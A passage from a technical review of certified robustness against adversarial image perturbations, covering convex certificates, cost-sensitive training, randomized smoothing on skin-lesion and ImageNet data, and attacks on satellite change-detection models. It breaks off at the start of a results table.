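Wong and Kolter (2017) developed these certificates in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* for networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise.

An attacker can reach a certain set of logits within the budget. Certifying an image against label k means showing that the true label scores higher than k everywhere in this set. But the set has a complicated shape, and searching it exactly takes too long for all but small networks. Wong and Kolter enclose it in a larger convex set, which is much easier to search. If the true label scores higher than k everywhere in the larger set, it also does so everywhere in the original set.

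They obtain the larger set by loosening each ReLU unit. Given the lowest and highest input a unit can receive, they let its output lie anywhere in the triangle around the unit's bent graph, not just on the graph.

The loosening can make the certificate fail even when no attack exists. As an invented example, suppose the attacker can set a number a anywhere between −ε and ε. Two units both output max(0, a), and the true label's lead over k is 0.3, minus the first unit's output, plus the second's. The two outputs are equal whatever the attacker does, so the lead stays at 0.3. After the loosening, the outputs can differ. With ε = 1 and a = 0, each can be anything from 0 to 0.5, so the smallest lead is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and the certificate fails. With ε = 0.4, the outputs can differ by at most 0.2, so the smallest lead is 0.1 and the certificate holds.

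Finding the smallest lead in the larger set is a linear program, and each image needs one for every wrong label. Solving them all would still be too slow. Wong and Kolter instead use the dual problem, which gives a value at or below the true minimum after a single backward pass through a modified network. Within the budget, the true label's lead over label k can't fall below this value, so it is a guaranteed margin. If the guaranteed margin is positive, no attack within the budget can change the prediction to k, but if it is negative, such an attack may or may not exist.

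The certificates give little information about networks not trained for them. On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, PGD caused errors on 81.68% of images for an ordinary network, while the certificate failed on 100%. Wong and Kolter then trained a network to have large guaranteed margins. On that network, PGD caused errors on 4.11% of images and the certificate failed on 5.82%, so its true error rate under attack lies between the two. The training took about five hours, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

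In the worst case, the computation grows with the square of the number of hidden units. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, made this growth linear by using random projections to estimate the terms that take the most computation. Zhang and Evans used these estimates to train their CIFAR-10 networks. For MNIST they kept the slower method, because the estimates gave slightly worse results on networks small enough for both.

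### Two measures of costly errors

Overall robust error is the share of images for which at least one wrong label remains possible. Zhang and Evans restrict it to the labels that matter. For a cost matrix of zeros and ones, they define

cost-sensitive robust error = 1 − (images with every costly label excluded) / (images whose class has a costly label)

If the only costly error is classifying a four as a nine, the measure is the share of images of fours for which "nine" remains possible.

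For matrices with other values, they define the robust cost:

robust cost = (sum of C(y, k) over these images and all labels k not excluded) / (images whose class has a costly label)

In the earlier pedestrian matrix, for example, "cyclist" costs 1 and "empty road" costs 20. If an image of a pedestrian has guaranteed margins of −0.3 over "cyclist" and 1.2 over "empty road", the certificate excludes only "empty road", and the image adds 1 to the sum.

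### The training objective

The network learns by minimising

average of L(x, y) + α · Σⱼ [ average over images of class j of log( 1 + Σₖ C(j, k) · exp(−m(x, k)) ) ]

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on unaltered images, which keeps the network accurate. The second term covers every seed class j that has at least one costly label, and m(x, k) is the guaranteed margin over label k. Averaging within each class prevents large classes from dominating.

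If every wrong label has a cost of 1, the logarithm is the cross-entropy the model would have if its lead over every other label shrank to the guaranteed margin. At a higher cost, the network needs a larger margin to reach the same value. With one costly label and a guaranteed margin of 2, the logarithm is 0.13 for a cost of 1 and 0.86 for a cost of 10. To bring it down to 0.13 at a cost of 10, the network needs a margin of 4.3. The additional 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10.

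The constant α sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. Zhang and Evans tried a range of values for each task and chose the one with the lowest cost-sensitive error on held-out images, provided the ordinary error rate stayed below 4% on MNIST or 35% on CIFAR-10.

### Chosen pairs on MNIST

The MNIST experiments used a small convolutional network and an L-infinity budget of 0.2. As a baseline, Zhang and Evans trained the same network for overall robustness with Wong and Kolter's method. It misclassified 3.39% of unaltered test images and had an overall robust error of 13.80%. The errors were spread unevenly across pairs of digits. The certificate failed to exclude "nine" for 10.08% of fours but only 0.26% of ones.

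They then trained a separate network for each task. The table shows the cost-sensitive robust error for ten of the thirteen tasks.

| Errors with a cost | Pairs | Baseline | Cost-sensitive | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0.92% | 0.31% | 66% |
| 6 to 5 | 1 | 3.55% | 0.42% | 88% |
| 4 to 9 | 1 | 10.08% | 1.02% | 90% |
| 8 to any digit | 9 | 22.28% | 5.75% | 74% |
| Any digit to 1 | 9 | 2.23% | 0.14% | 94% |
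| Any digit to 8 | 9 | 5.24% | 0.54% | 90% |
| Ten random pairs | 10 | 5.01% | 2.18% | 56% |
| Ten most vulnerable pairs | 10 | 11.14% | 7.02% | 37% |
| Odd digits to any digit | 45 | 14.45% | 9.97% | 31% |
| Even digits to any digit | 45 | 13.13% | 9.44% | 28% |

Ordinary accuracy hardly changed, with error rates between 2.49% and 3.52%. Some of the reductions involve few images. The test set has 980 zeros, so the first row is a drop from nine images to three. For fours, the number fell from 99 to 10.

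The reduction is generally larger when the matrix is sparse, meaning few class pairs have a cost. Zhang and Evans argue that training for overall robustness uses much of a network's capacity to prevent errors that don't matter, so a sparser matrix frees more capacity to prevent the errors that do matter.

The number of pairs can't be the whole explanation. Five rows in the middle of the table have nine or ten pairs, but their reductions range from 37% to 94%. The direction of the errors probably matters too. Suppose a network adds 1 to its "four" logit for every image. Its guaranteed margin of four over nine rises by 1 on every image of a four, and its margin of nine over four falls by 1 on every image of a nine. If only mistaking a four for a nine has a cost, the robustness term improves, and only the need for accuracy on unaltered images limits the shift. The same kind of shift works when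 all costly errors start from one digit or all end at one digit, but it fails when errors in both directions have a cost. The ten most vulnerable pairs, which were selected for being the hardest, probably include both directions between four and nine, because about 10% of fours and 10% of nines in the baseline lacked a certificate against the other digit.

Pairs with no cost drop out of the robustness term. A network trained only to resist attacks that turn fours into nines is therefore not trained to resist the reverse, and a shift like the one above makes the reverse easier. For these tasks, Zhang and Evans report only the errors that have a cost, so the loss of protection against other errors is unknown. All pairs share the same hidden layers, which probably preserves some of that protection. But in a network with no robustness training, the certificate failed for every pair on every image,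 so a developer who enters a zero by mistake could lose much of the protection for that pair.

### CIFAR-10 and errors across groups

On CIFAR-10, the budget was 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. The baseline misclassified 31.80% of unaltered test images.

| Errors with a cost | Baseline | Cost-sensitive | Ordinary error, cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog to bird | 19.90% | 1.20% | 27.88% |
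| Cat to airplane | 9.30% | 2.60% | 28.63% |
| Dog to any class | 57.20% | 28.90% | 30.69% |
| Truck to any class | 35.60% | 15.40% | 31.55% |
| Any class to deer | 16.99% | 3.77% | 26.69% |
| Any class to ship | 9.42% | 3.06% | 24.80% |
| Animals to vehicles | 16.67% | 7.42% | 26.65% |
| Vehicles to animals | 12.07% | 8.00% | 27.60% |

Every cost-sensitive network was also more accurate than the baseline on unaltered images. One likely reason is that it was trained to resist fewer kinds of error. Another is that the new objective has a separate term for ordinary accuracy, which the baseline's objective lacks. Training a network with the new objective and equal costs for all 90 pairs would separate these effects, but none of the tasks has such a cost matrix.

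The last two rows give guarantees against coarse errors. For 92.6% of animal photographs, no perturbation within the budget can make the first of these networks output a vehicle. The worst-case attack by Ma and colleagues can't establish that, however many targets it tries. But a different network was protected against mistaking vehicles for animals, and no single network received both protections.

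These networks are still far from practical use, because they mislabel about 25% to 32% of unaltered photographs, compared with about 6% for the RobustBench leader. The high error rate also leads to more pessimistic certificates, which compare each costly label only with the true one. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a frog logits of 5 for "dog", 3 for "bird" and 2 for "frog". If "dog" keeps the highest logit under every permitted change, the network never outputs "bird". The certificate still counts the photograph as a possible frog-to-bird error, because "bird" scores higher than "frog".

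### Costs modelled on cheque forgery

Zhang and Evans also tested matrices with unequal costs, two of them loosely based on a forger who alters the digits on a cheque. In the first, only changes to a larger digit have a cost, equal to the square of the difference. Turning a one into a two costs 1, and turning it into a nine costs 64. The second matrix does the same for changes to a smaller digit. On CIFAR-10, turning a vehicle into an animal costs 10, and turning it into another vehicle costs 1.

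| Task | Robust cost, baseline | Robust cost, cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller digit to larger | 2.245 | 0.947 |
| Larger digit to smaller | 3.344 | 1.549 |
| Vehicles, CIFAR-10 | 4.183 | 3.095 |

The robust cost fell by more than half on both MNIST tasks and by about a quarter on the CIFAR-10 vehicle task. Ordinary error was 3.47% and 3.13% on the MNIST tasks, close to the baseline's 3.39%, and fell from 31.80% to 26.19% on CIFAR-10.

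### Ordinary cost-sensitive training under the same test

Developers can also put the costs into the ordinary training loss, without any certificate, instead of applying the lowest-cost rule to a finished network. Zhang and Evans compare this approach with their own in an appendix. They use the first forgery matrix but assign 0.1 to every change to a smaller digit, so these results don't match the table above exactly.

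| Training | Ordinary error | Mean cost, no attack | Robust cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.91% | 0.054 | 85.197 |
| Ordinary, cost-sensitive | 2.57% | 0.016 | 85.197 |
| Robust, equal costs | 3.49% | 0.252 | 1.982 |
| Robust, cost-sensitive | 3.38% | 0.060 | 0.915 |

Ordinary cost-sensitive training has the lowest cost without an attack, but its robust cost is 85.197, which matches that of the network trained without regard to cost to three decimals.

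The values match because 85.197 is the highest robust cost possible with this matrix, given the number of test images of each digit. The certificate therefore excluded no wrong label on any image, for either network. Zhang and Evans take the result as support for their expectation that standard cost-sensitive classifiers are ineffective against adversaries. The expectation is plausible, since PGD easily fools ordinary networks. But the certificate also excludes nothing when a network is merely unsuited to it, so we can't tell from this test whether ordinary cost-sensitive training reduces the damage from real attacks. Running an attack that targets cost, like those of Hartnett and colleagues, would have answered that question.

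Which of the two cost-sensitive networks is better depends on how often attacks occur. Without an attack, the robust network's mean cost per image is 0.044 higher. Under attack, its mean cost is at most 0.915, whereas the ordinary network's could reach 29.2 if an attacker caused the costliest error on every image. In that extreme case, the robust network has the lower mean cost overall once attackers alter more than about one image in 640. If attacks on the ordinary network did less damage, they would have to be more frequent to justify the robust one.

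### Sum or maximum

The limits of 85.197 and 29.2 both describe the case where the certificate excludes no labels. They differ because the robust cost adds the costs of all labels that remain possible, although an attacked image receives only one label. If the certificate fails to exclude two labels with costs of 1 and 10, the image adds 11 to the sum, but an attack on it can cost at most 10.

Zhang and Evans sum the costs because, they say, an image should count for more if an attacker can turn it into more of the costly classes. An alternative is to count only the highest cost among the labels that remain possible for each image, and average that over the images. This gives a tighter limit on the mean cost that any attacker can cause. For a matrix of zeros and ones, it equals the cost-sensitive robust error, which counts each image once. The sum counts an image once for every costly label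 that remains possible, so the paper's two measures differ even for these matrices.

The sum and the maximum can rank models in opposite orders. In the first forgery matrix, turning a four into a five, six, seven, eight or nine costs 1, 4, 9, 16 or 25. Suppose that one network's certificate excludes only "nine" for an image of a four, and another's excludes everything except "nine":

| Costly labels still possible | Sum | Maximum |
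|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7 and 8 | 30 | 16 |
| 9 | 25 | 25 |

The sum favours the second network, although an attack on it can do more harm.

The published totals don't show how much this matters in the experiments. On the vehicle task, an image with no label excluded adds 63 to the sum (six animals at 10 each and three vehicles at 1) but would add only 10 under the maximum. Depending on how the failures are distributed, using the maximum would change the baseline's score from 4.183 to between 0.66 and 4.18, and the cost-sensitive network's from 3.095 to between 0.49 and 3.10. The worst single attack probably became less costly too, but the totals aren't enough to prove it. Recomputing the scores would require only the guaranteed margins, which the published code can produce.

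The sum is a reasonable way to track how many weak points remain. It falls when a network excludes four of five equally costly labels, for instance, while the maximum stays the same. Also, if attackers choose a wrong label at random and always reach it unless the certificate excludes it, the mean cost on a ten-class dataset is exactly one ninth of the robust cost. However, the sum overestimates the harm an attacker can do, by a factor of up to 6.3 on the vehicle task.

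The training objective is less affected because it uses the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which acts as a smooth maximum. The label with the highest cost relative to its margin dominates, but the others still receive some weight. Xin, Chen and colleagues kept the sum in their version of the robust cost in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023). One of their CIFAR-10 tasks has three costly labels with costs of 1, 1 and 10, so an image with none of them ruled out counts as 12.

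### Costs without an application

Zhang and Evans invented all of these costs. They explain that MNIST and CIFAR-10 are toy datasets with no obvious matrix that would correspond to a real security problem, so they designed tasks to cover different kinds of matrix. This is reasonable if the aim is to show that the method works with many matrices, and the method lowered the costly error in every task they tabulated. The results are weaker evidence of how much a real application would gain, because the reductions ranged from 28% to 94% depending on which pairs had a cost.

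A real matrix might contain few zeros, since most errors do at least a little harm. In the appendix's matrix, every error has a cost, and cost-sensitive training still reduced the robust cost to 0.915, 54% below the 1.982 from robust training at equal costs.

The invented costs in the forgery matrix can be far from real ones. Changing a one to a nine gains the forger $8,000 if it is the first digit of $1,000, and $8 if it is the last digit of $1,001, but a matrix of digit pairs assigns both changes the same cost. The matrix also squares the difference between the digits, while the forger's profit grows in proportion to it.

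A developer may also need different costs for attacks and for ordinary mistakes. Zhang and Evans used the same matrix for both in their appendix, but they point out that flagging a harmless program as malware has a cost in everyday use even if no attacker wants that error.

Medical images have more natural costs, as in the earlier tumour example. Xin and colleagues used a dataset of skin lesions and state that the convex bound is not feasible at that scale.

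## Cost-sensitive certificates for larger models: randomized smoothing and skin lesions

Xin and colleagues (ICML 2025) replaced the convex certificates with randomized smoothing, which needs only a network's predictions and so works for networks of any size. This let them certify cost-sensitive classifiers on ImageNet and on photographs of skin lesions.

### Voting over noisy copies

To smooth a classifier, a developer makes many copies of an image and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value. The developer then runs the classifier on every noisy copy and outputs the most common label.

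An attacker who alters the image only moves the centre of this cloud of noisy copies. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so the vote shares can't change much. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the exact limit. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. If a label's vote share is p, a perturbation of L2 norm d can't push that share below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) or above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + d/σ). The worst case is a classifier whose boundary is a plane at right angles to the perturbation.

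The leading label, with share p₁, therefore stays ahead of the runner-up, with share p₂, for every perturbation shorter than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

This is the standard certified radius. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger one from these two shares alone.

The proof holds for any network, but the network has to recognise very noisy images. With σ = 0.5, the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of half the brightness range. Developers therefore train the network on noisy images, but accuracy still suffers. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier that labelled 67% correctly without an attack. A radius of 3.0 required more noise, and the figures fell to 12% certified and 44% correct without an attack.

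### Counting only the harmful labels

The standard radius protects against every wrong label, including harmless ones. Xin and colleagues define two radii that use the cost matrix. The groupwise radius replaces the runner-up's share with the highest share of any label that has a cost for the true class. The pairwise radius uses the share of a single costly label k:

groupwise radius = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(highest share of a costly label) )

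pairwise radius for k = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(share of k) )

No costly label can have a larger share than the runner-up, so the groupwise radius is at least as large as the standard one. For the same reason, the pairwise radius is at least as large as the groupwise one. If every wrong label has a cost, the groupwise and standard radii are equal.

Suppose that σ is 0.5 and the true class gets 60% of the votes, a harmless runner-up 30% and the harmful class 2%, with the rest going to other harmless labels. The standard radius is 0.25 × (0.253 + 0.524), or about 0.19. The cost-sensitive radius is 0.25 × (0.253 + 2.054), or about 0.58. Only the second is large enough for a budget of 0.5. The limits on the vote shares show why:

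| Label | Share before the attack | Limit under a perturbation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True class | 60% | At least 23% |
| Harmless runner-up | 30% | At most 68% |
| Harmful class | 2% | At most 15% |

The attacker may be able to make the runner-up win, but the harmful class can't overtake the true one.

As with the convex certificates, an image that the model misclassifies gets no credit, even if the wrong label is harmless, because both new radii are then zero. The radii also depend on the true class, which determines the row of the cost matrix. A tester knows the true class, but a doctor with a new photograph does not. The doctor can still learn how far the model's answer is from changing to each of the other labels, but not whether the answer is right.

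### From a sample of votes to a guarantee

Nobody can compute the vote shares exactly, so both methods estimate them from a sample. Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 noisy copies to guess the leading label. They then classify 100,000 fresh copies, count the votes for that label and compute a lower bound on its true share. The bound is wrong with probability at most α, which they set to 0.1%. To keep the statistics simple, they assume all remaining votes go to a single runner-up.

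That assumption makes the estimated radius unnecessarily small when the remaining votes are spread over several labels. In the example, it gives the runner-up 40% instead of 30%, and the estimated radius falls to about 0.12. Xin and colleagues instead compute separate bounds for the costly labels. They use half of α for the lower bound on the leading label and divide the other half equally among upper bounds on the costly labels. With 100,000 samples, the example's cost-sensitive radius is about 0.57, close to the exact value.

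Splitting α makes each bound a little looser, so the standard estimate is sometimes larger. On CIFAR-10, with a network trained on noisy images, it was larger in 0.9% of cases when one label had a cost and in 22.1% when all nine did. The algorithm computes both estimates and returns the larger. Xin and colleagues prove the 99.9% confidence level for each estimate separately, but not for the larger of the two. By the reasoning in their proof, the larger could be wrong in up to 0.15% of cases instead of 0.1%, which hardly matters in practice.

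### Training for a wider margin

A developer can apply these certificates to any finished network, but Xin and colleagues also train networks to have larger radii. An earlier version of their work, *Provably Robust Cost-Sensitive Learning via Randomized Smoothing*, gave guarantees for matrices of zeros and ones. The published method, Margin-CS, puts the costs themselves into the training loss, which has three terms:

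1. the ordinary cross-entropy, computed on noisy images
2. a penalty for small radii on images whose class has no costly label
3. a penalty for small pairwise radii on the other images, with each costly label's penalty multiplied by its cost

Vote counts are whole numbers, so the method can't use gradients to improve them. It instead computes the radii from the network's probabilities, averaged over the noisy copies.

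The penalty for an image with radius r is γ − r if r lies between 0 and a threshold γ, and zero otherwise. It therefore doesn't apply to images that the network misclassifies, which only the cross-entropy penalizes, or to images whose radius has already reached γ. Xin and colleagues set γ to 4 for ordinary images and 16 for sensitive ones, so training keeps increasing the radius of sensitive images beyond the point where the penalty stops for ordinary ones.

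The weights on the two penalties determine how much accuracy the developer gives up. In one series of CIFAR-10 tests where errors on cats had a cost, raising both weights from 1 to 6 increased the certified share of cats from 22% to 81% and lowered overall accuracy from 69% to 58%. For their main results, Xin and colleagues chose a weight of 3, which kept accuracy at about the level of ordinary smoothing. A developer who cares more about cats could choose a higher weight.

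### Cats that no attack can turn into dogs

The main CIFAR-10 tests used σ = 0.5 and an L2 budget of 0.5. The table shows the share of cat images for which the certificate rules out every error that has a cost. MACER, an earlier method, maximises the standard radius, and SmoothAdv applies adversarial training to smoothed classifiers. The reweighted versions give cats more weight in the loss but don't use the radii.

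| Training | Cat to any class | Cat to bird, deer or dog | Cat to dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 22.3% | 33.6% | 50.4% |
| MACER | 27.3% | 38.5% | 54.3% |
| SmoothAdv | 27.1% | 38.7% | 57.1% |
| Noisy images, reweighted | 50.6% | 64.3% | 72.3% |
| SmoothAdv, reweighted | 53.5% | 75.3% | 80.4% |
| Margin-CS | 54.8% | 80.4% | 92.4% |

The first row shows a single network, whose certified share rises from 22.3% to 50.4% without retraining, only because one wrong label counts in the last column instead of nine. The other rows differ from the first because of training. In the first column, every wrong label has a cost, so the cost-sensitive radius equals the standard one and the rise from MACER's 27.3% to 54.8% comes entirely from training.

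Most of that rise also occurs without the margin penalty. Reweighted SmoothAdv reaches 53.5%, only 13 of the 1,000 cat images short of Margin-CS. The margin penalty helps much more when few labels have a cost, because it can target those labels alone.

Xin and colleagues found that a weight of just 1.1 worked best in nearly all cases. Their formula may explain why reweighting has an effect even with so small a weight. It averages the loss over cats and over all other images separately, then adds the two averages. If the code does the same, each cat counts about ten times as much as any other image.

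The gains came with more errors on dogs, which the overall accuracy of 67.5% does not reveal. Compared with MACER, Margin-CS cut the error rate on unaltered cats from 40.1% to 11.1%, but it labelled 44.3% of dogs as cats, up from 13.6%, and its total error rate on dogs rose from 31.0% to 53.5%. The network has partly learned to favour the label "cat" for uncertain images, much like the shift in logits that helped some of Zhang and Evans's tasks. Xin and colleagues consider this acceptable because errors on dogs had no cost in this test, and they suggest more balanced training as future work.

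They also report robust costs, but some of these conflict with the certified shares, which are safer to compare. When only one type of error has a cost, and that cost is 1, the robust cost must equal the share of images without a certificate. For cats misclassified as dogs, the network trained on noisy images should therefore have a robust cost of 0.50, but the published figure is 0.18.

### From ten classes to a thousand

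On Imagenette and the full ImageNet, Xin and colleagues protected chosen classes against every wrong label. The table shows the certified share of images in the protected classes, again at a budget of 0.5.

| Dataset and protected class | Best ordinary method | Best reweighted method | Margin-CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, gas pump | 64.6% | 73.3% | 81.1% |
| ImageNet, street sign | 70% | 78% | 84% |
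| ImageNet, traffic light | 67% | 78% | 76% |
| ImageNet, two kinds of lizard | 45% | 53% | 61% |

The ImageNet results show that the method runs at a scale the convex certificates can't reach. They are weaker evidence of which training method is best. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so each single-class figure has a standard error of about 5 to 7 percentage points. Xin and colleagues write that Margin-CS is consistently the best, but reweighted SmoothAdv beat it on traffic lights. Protection also lowered overall accuracy here, with the Margin-CS networks labelling about 54% of all images correctly, compared with 58.5% for MACER.

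To compare Margin-CS directly with Zhang and Evans's convex method, they went back to CIFAR-10 and halved both σ and the budget to 0.25. When the only error with a cost was turning a cat into a dog, the two methods certified nearly the same share of cats, 92.4% for the convex method and 93.5% for Margin-CS, but overall accuracy was 61.2% with the convex method and 80.9% with Margin-CS. When turning a cat into a bird, deer or dog had costs of 1, 1 and 10, accuracy was similar, and the robust cost was 2.78 for the convex method and 2.39 for Margin-CS.

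Smoothing therefore mainly preserves accuracy in this comparison. In return, the developer accepts a guarantee with a small chance of being wrong and a classifier that must process many noisy copies of each image. Xin and colleagues add that the convex method may give slightly tighter guarantees where it is feasible. Their own method takes longer as the number of costly pairs grows, which could be a problem for a 1,000-class matrix with few zeros.

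### Skin lesions at 10 to 1

*The HAM10000 dataset* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) released 10,015 close-up photographs of pigmented skin lesions for academic machine learning. Xin and colleagues, who call the dataset HAM10k, grouped its seven diagnoses into "benign" and "malignant". They assigned a cost of 10 to classifying a malignant lesion as benign and a cost of 1 to the reverse error.

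With only two labels, the groupwise radius again equals the standard one, so this experiment tests the training but not the new certificate. MACER, the best ordinary method, certified 21.1%, and Margin-CS certified 34.4%. These appear to be percentages of the malignant images alone, since the certified share is no higher than the recall (the share of malignant lesions that the model recognises without an attack) in any row of the results. Precision is the share of "malignant" answers that are correct.

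| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 82.9% | 51.0% | 15.0% | 11.8% |
| SmoothMix | 83.1% | 40.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| MACER | 82.7% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 21.1% |
| SmoothAdv, reweighted | 81.8% | 39.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% |
| Margin-CS | 83.2% | 52.0% | 41.3% | 34.4% |
| Always "benign" | 83.8% | – | 0% | 0% |
| Always "malignant" | 16.2% | 16.2% | 100% | 100% |

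The last two rows describe programs that ignore the photograph. They follow from the dataset's 1,113 melanomas and 514 basal cell carcinomas, as counted in *Skin cancer classification leveraging multi-directional compact convolutional neural network ensembles*, if the test images have the same mix. (Xin and colleagues' appendix lists the melanomas as "dermatofibroma", a benign growth, but presumably that is only a slip in the text.)

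None of the trained models is more accurate than always answering "benign". SmoothMix, which trains a network to be less confident about images altered by an attack, has almost the same accuracy as Margin-CS but misses more than 99% of malignant lesions. *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification* warns that overall accuracy can mislead on this dataset for this reason.

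Margin-CS correctly classifies about 41 of every 100 malignant lesions, and no attack within the budget can change the answer for 34 of those. It misses the other 59 with no attacker involved, so ordinary errors are a much larger problem than attacks. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* lists a classifier by Ferris and colleagues that found 96% of the malignant cases in its test but cleared only 42.5% of the benign ones. Board-certified dermatologists in the same study found 64.7% and cleared 65.4%. Margin-CS clears about 93% of benign lesions, based on the figures in the table. The images differ between the studies, but the model clearly labels lesions benign far more often than a cost ratio of 10 to 1 would justify.

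It is impossible to tell how much of the low recall is due to smoothing. Xin and colleagues give a recall of 39.3% and a precision of 3.4% for a standard classifier, but these can't both be right unless fewer than 9% of the test images were malignant. Otherwise, the classifier would have to label more images as malignant than there are images in the test set.

### Who chose 10 to 1

Xin and colleagues set the ratio themselves and don't derive it from clinical data or attribute it to doctors. The ratio determines whether the model is better than always answering "malignant". Without an attack, Margin-CS has a mean cost of about 1.0 per image at 10 to 1, compared with 0.84 for always answering "malignant". The model has the lower cost only if a missed cancer is less than about eight times as bad as a false alarm. At 4 to 1, the ratio that Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates preferred for their training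 weights, the model's mean cost is 0.44, and always answering "malignant" still has a mean cost of 0.84.

Part of the problem is that the costs affect only the training, and the finished model still outputs the label with the most votes. Under Elkan's rule, a doctor with these costs should treat a lesion as malignant once the probability of cancer exceeds 1/11, or 9.1%. A clinic could apply a similar threshold to the votes. If "malignant" needed only 9.1% of them, the certified radius of every malignant lesion above the threshold would be 0.67 larger than under majority voting. A malignant lesion with 30% of the votes, which the majority rule misses, would have a radius of 0.41. The lower threshold would also give less protection against false alarms. For a benign lesion with 5% of the votes for "malignant", the radius would shrink from 0.82 to 0.15. Vote shares aren't calibrated probabilities,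 so the clinic would have to tune the threshold on real cases.

The division into benign and malignant is also open to dispute. Xin and colleagues count the dataset's 327 actinic keratoses, rough patches caused by sun damage, as benign. *Explainable AI-Based Skin Cancer Detection* counts the same images, whose class also includes an early form of carcinoma, as malignant. A model that labels them benign is therefore correct under the first division but makes the most serious error under the second.

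Finally, a smoothed classifier can abstain, and a cost matrix has no column for abstentions. The algorithm of Cohen and colleagues abstains when neither of the top two labels has a clear lead among the noisy copies of an image. On ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make it abstain far more often, even with perturbations inside the certified radius, by bringing the top two labels close to a tie. An abstention does little harm if a dermatologist then examines the lesion, but it does a great deal if the patient goes home without being examined.

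### What a budget of 0.5 allows on a skin photograph

When a perturbation is spread evenly, the same L2 budget allows a smaller change per value on a larger image. A budget of 0.5 can change every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps. Xin and colleagues give 299 by 299 pixels as the typical size of a HAM10k image after cropping, which makes 268,203 values. The same budget can change each of these by only a quarter of a step. The attacker could instead concentrate the change, for example by altering a 10 by 10 pixel patch by seven steps in each colour.

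Brightening the whole photograph by a single step, which no dermatologist would notice, has an L2 norm of 2.03, four times the budget, so the certificate doesn't cover it or the larger differences between two cameras or two lamps. Raising the budget wouldn't help with this amount of noise, because at σ = 0.5 the sampling can certify a radius of at most about 1.9, even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label. More noise would raise that limit, and Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images stay recognisable under more noise, but fine details of a lesion might be lost.

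### Cheaper certificates in 2026

No direct successor to Xin and colleagues' method seems to have appeared by autumn 2026. Researchers have mostly worked on making smoothing faster. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image, and *RRISE* (2026) gives a total of more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues replace most of the sampling with a calculation on the network's probabilities in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026). They report that this cuts the computation per image nearly tenfold and removes the need to train on noisy images.

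*RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares, and the pairwise formula could presumably use those predictions. But such shortcuts can change what the guarantee means. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) offers lower-compute substitutes for certificates with what it calls marginal guarantees, which hold on average over many images, not for each one. An average can hide failures in a small class. If 1% of all guarantees on the skin images were wrong, and all the wrong ones were for malignant lesions, about 6% of malignant lesions would have a false guarantee.

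*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) leaves the labels unchanged and tries to detect the attack. It guarantees that the system refuses every adversarial example within an L2 budget, but the system also refuses some unaltered images. An older family of detectors instead guarantees that every image it flags is adversarial, but it misses some attacks. The paper notes that the choice between them depends on whether a false alarm or a missed attack does more harm.

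## Hidden changes and false alarms: scoring attacks on satellite images and segmentation

The attacks described so far gave each image one wrong label. Semantic segmentation models label every pixel, so one attack on a 512 by 512 image can cause up to 262,144 errors. Those errors can also differ in kind. In a satellite image, an attack might make the model miss a new building in one corner and detect a nonexistent one in another.

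Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, counted such failures separately for models that compare two satellite images of the same place.

### Comparing two images of one place

A semantic change detection model receives an earlier and a later image. It labels the land cover of every pixel at both dates and classifies each pixel as changed or unchanged. The final output keeps the land cover labels only where the model detects a change, for example from "low vegetation" to "building". Every other pixel is labeled "no change".

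Yu and colleagues tested six undefended models on four datasets of cities, cropland and dryland. Their main attack is untargeted PGD, which raises the cross-entropy loss of the final output in 10 steps, with a budget of 2/255 for each of the two images. They score the models with the F-score, which is twice the number of correctly labelled changed pixels, divided by the sum of the pixels the model labels as changed and the pixels that really changed. They measure an attack's success as the percentage drop in this score.

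Averaged over the datasets, the attack lowered the models' F-scores by 85% to 90%, from 61.5–76.0% to 8.0–11.3%. The F-score for locating change, which ignores land-cover type, fell by only 23% to 32%. Under attack, the models could often still locate changes but could not identify which land-cover type had replaced which.

Weak random noise lowered the overall score by at most 0.05%, and perturbations made on one model lowered another model's score by 4.4% on average. An attacker may be unable to alter the older image, perhaps because it is in an archive, but perturbing only the newer image still lowered the overall score by 53% to 70%. It also lowered the score for the older date by 25% to 58%, because the models combine information from both images.

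### Three failure rates

Yu and colleagues define a separate rate for each kind of failure:

| Failure | Pixels counted | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden change | Real changes that the attack makes the model miss | Real changes the model detected before the attack |
| False change | Unchanged land that the attacked model reports as changed | All unchanged land |
| Wrong meaning | Detected changes with the wrong land cover at either date | Real changes the attacked model detects |

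Only the rate for hidden changes compares the model's output with its output before the attack. The other two also include errors the model already made. On the SECOND dataset of urban images, the results under the main attack were:

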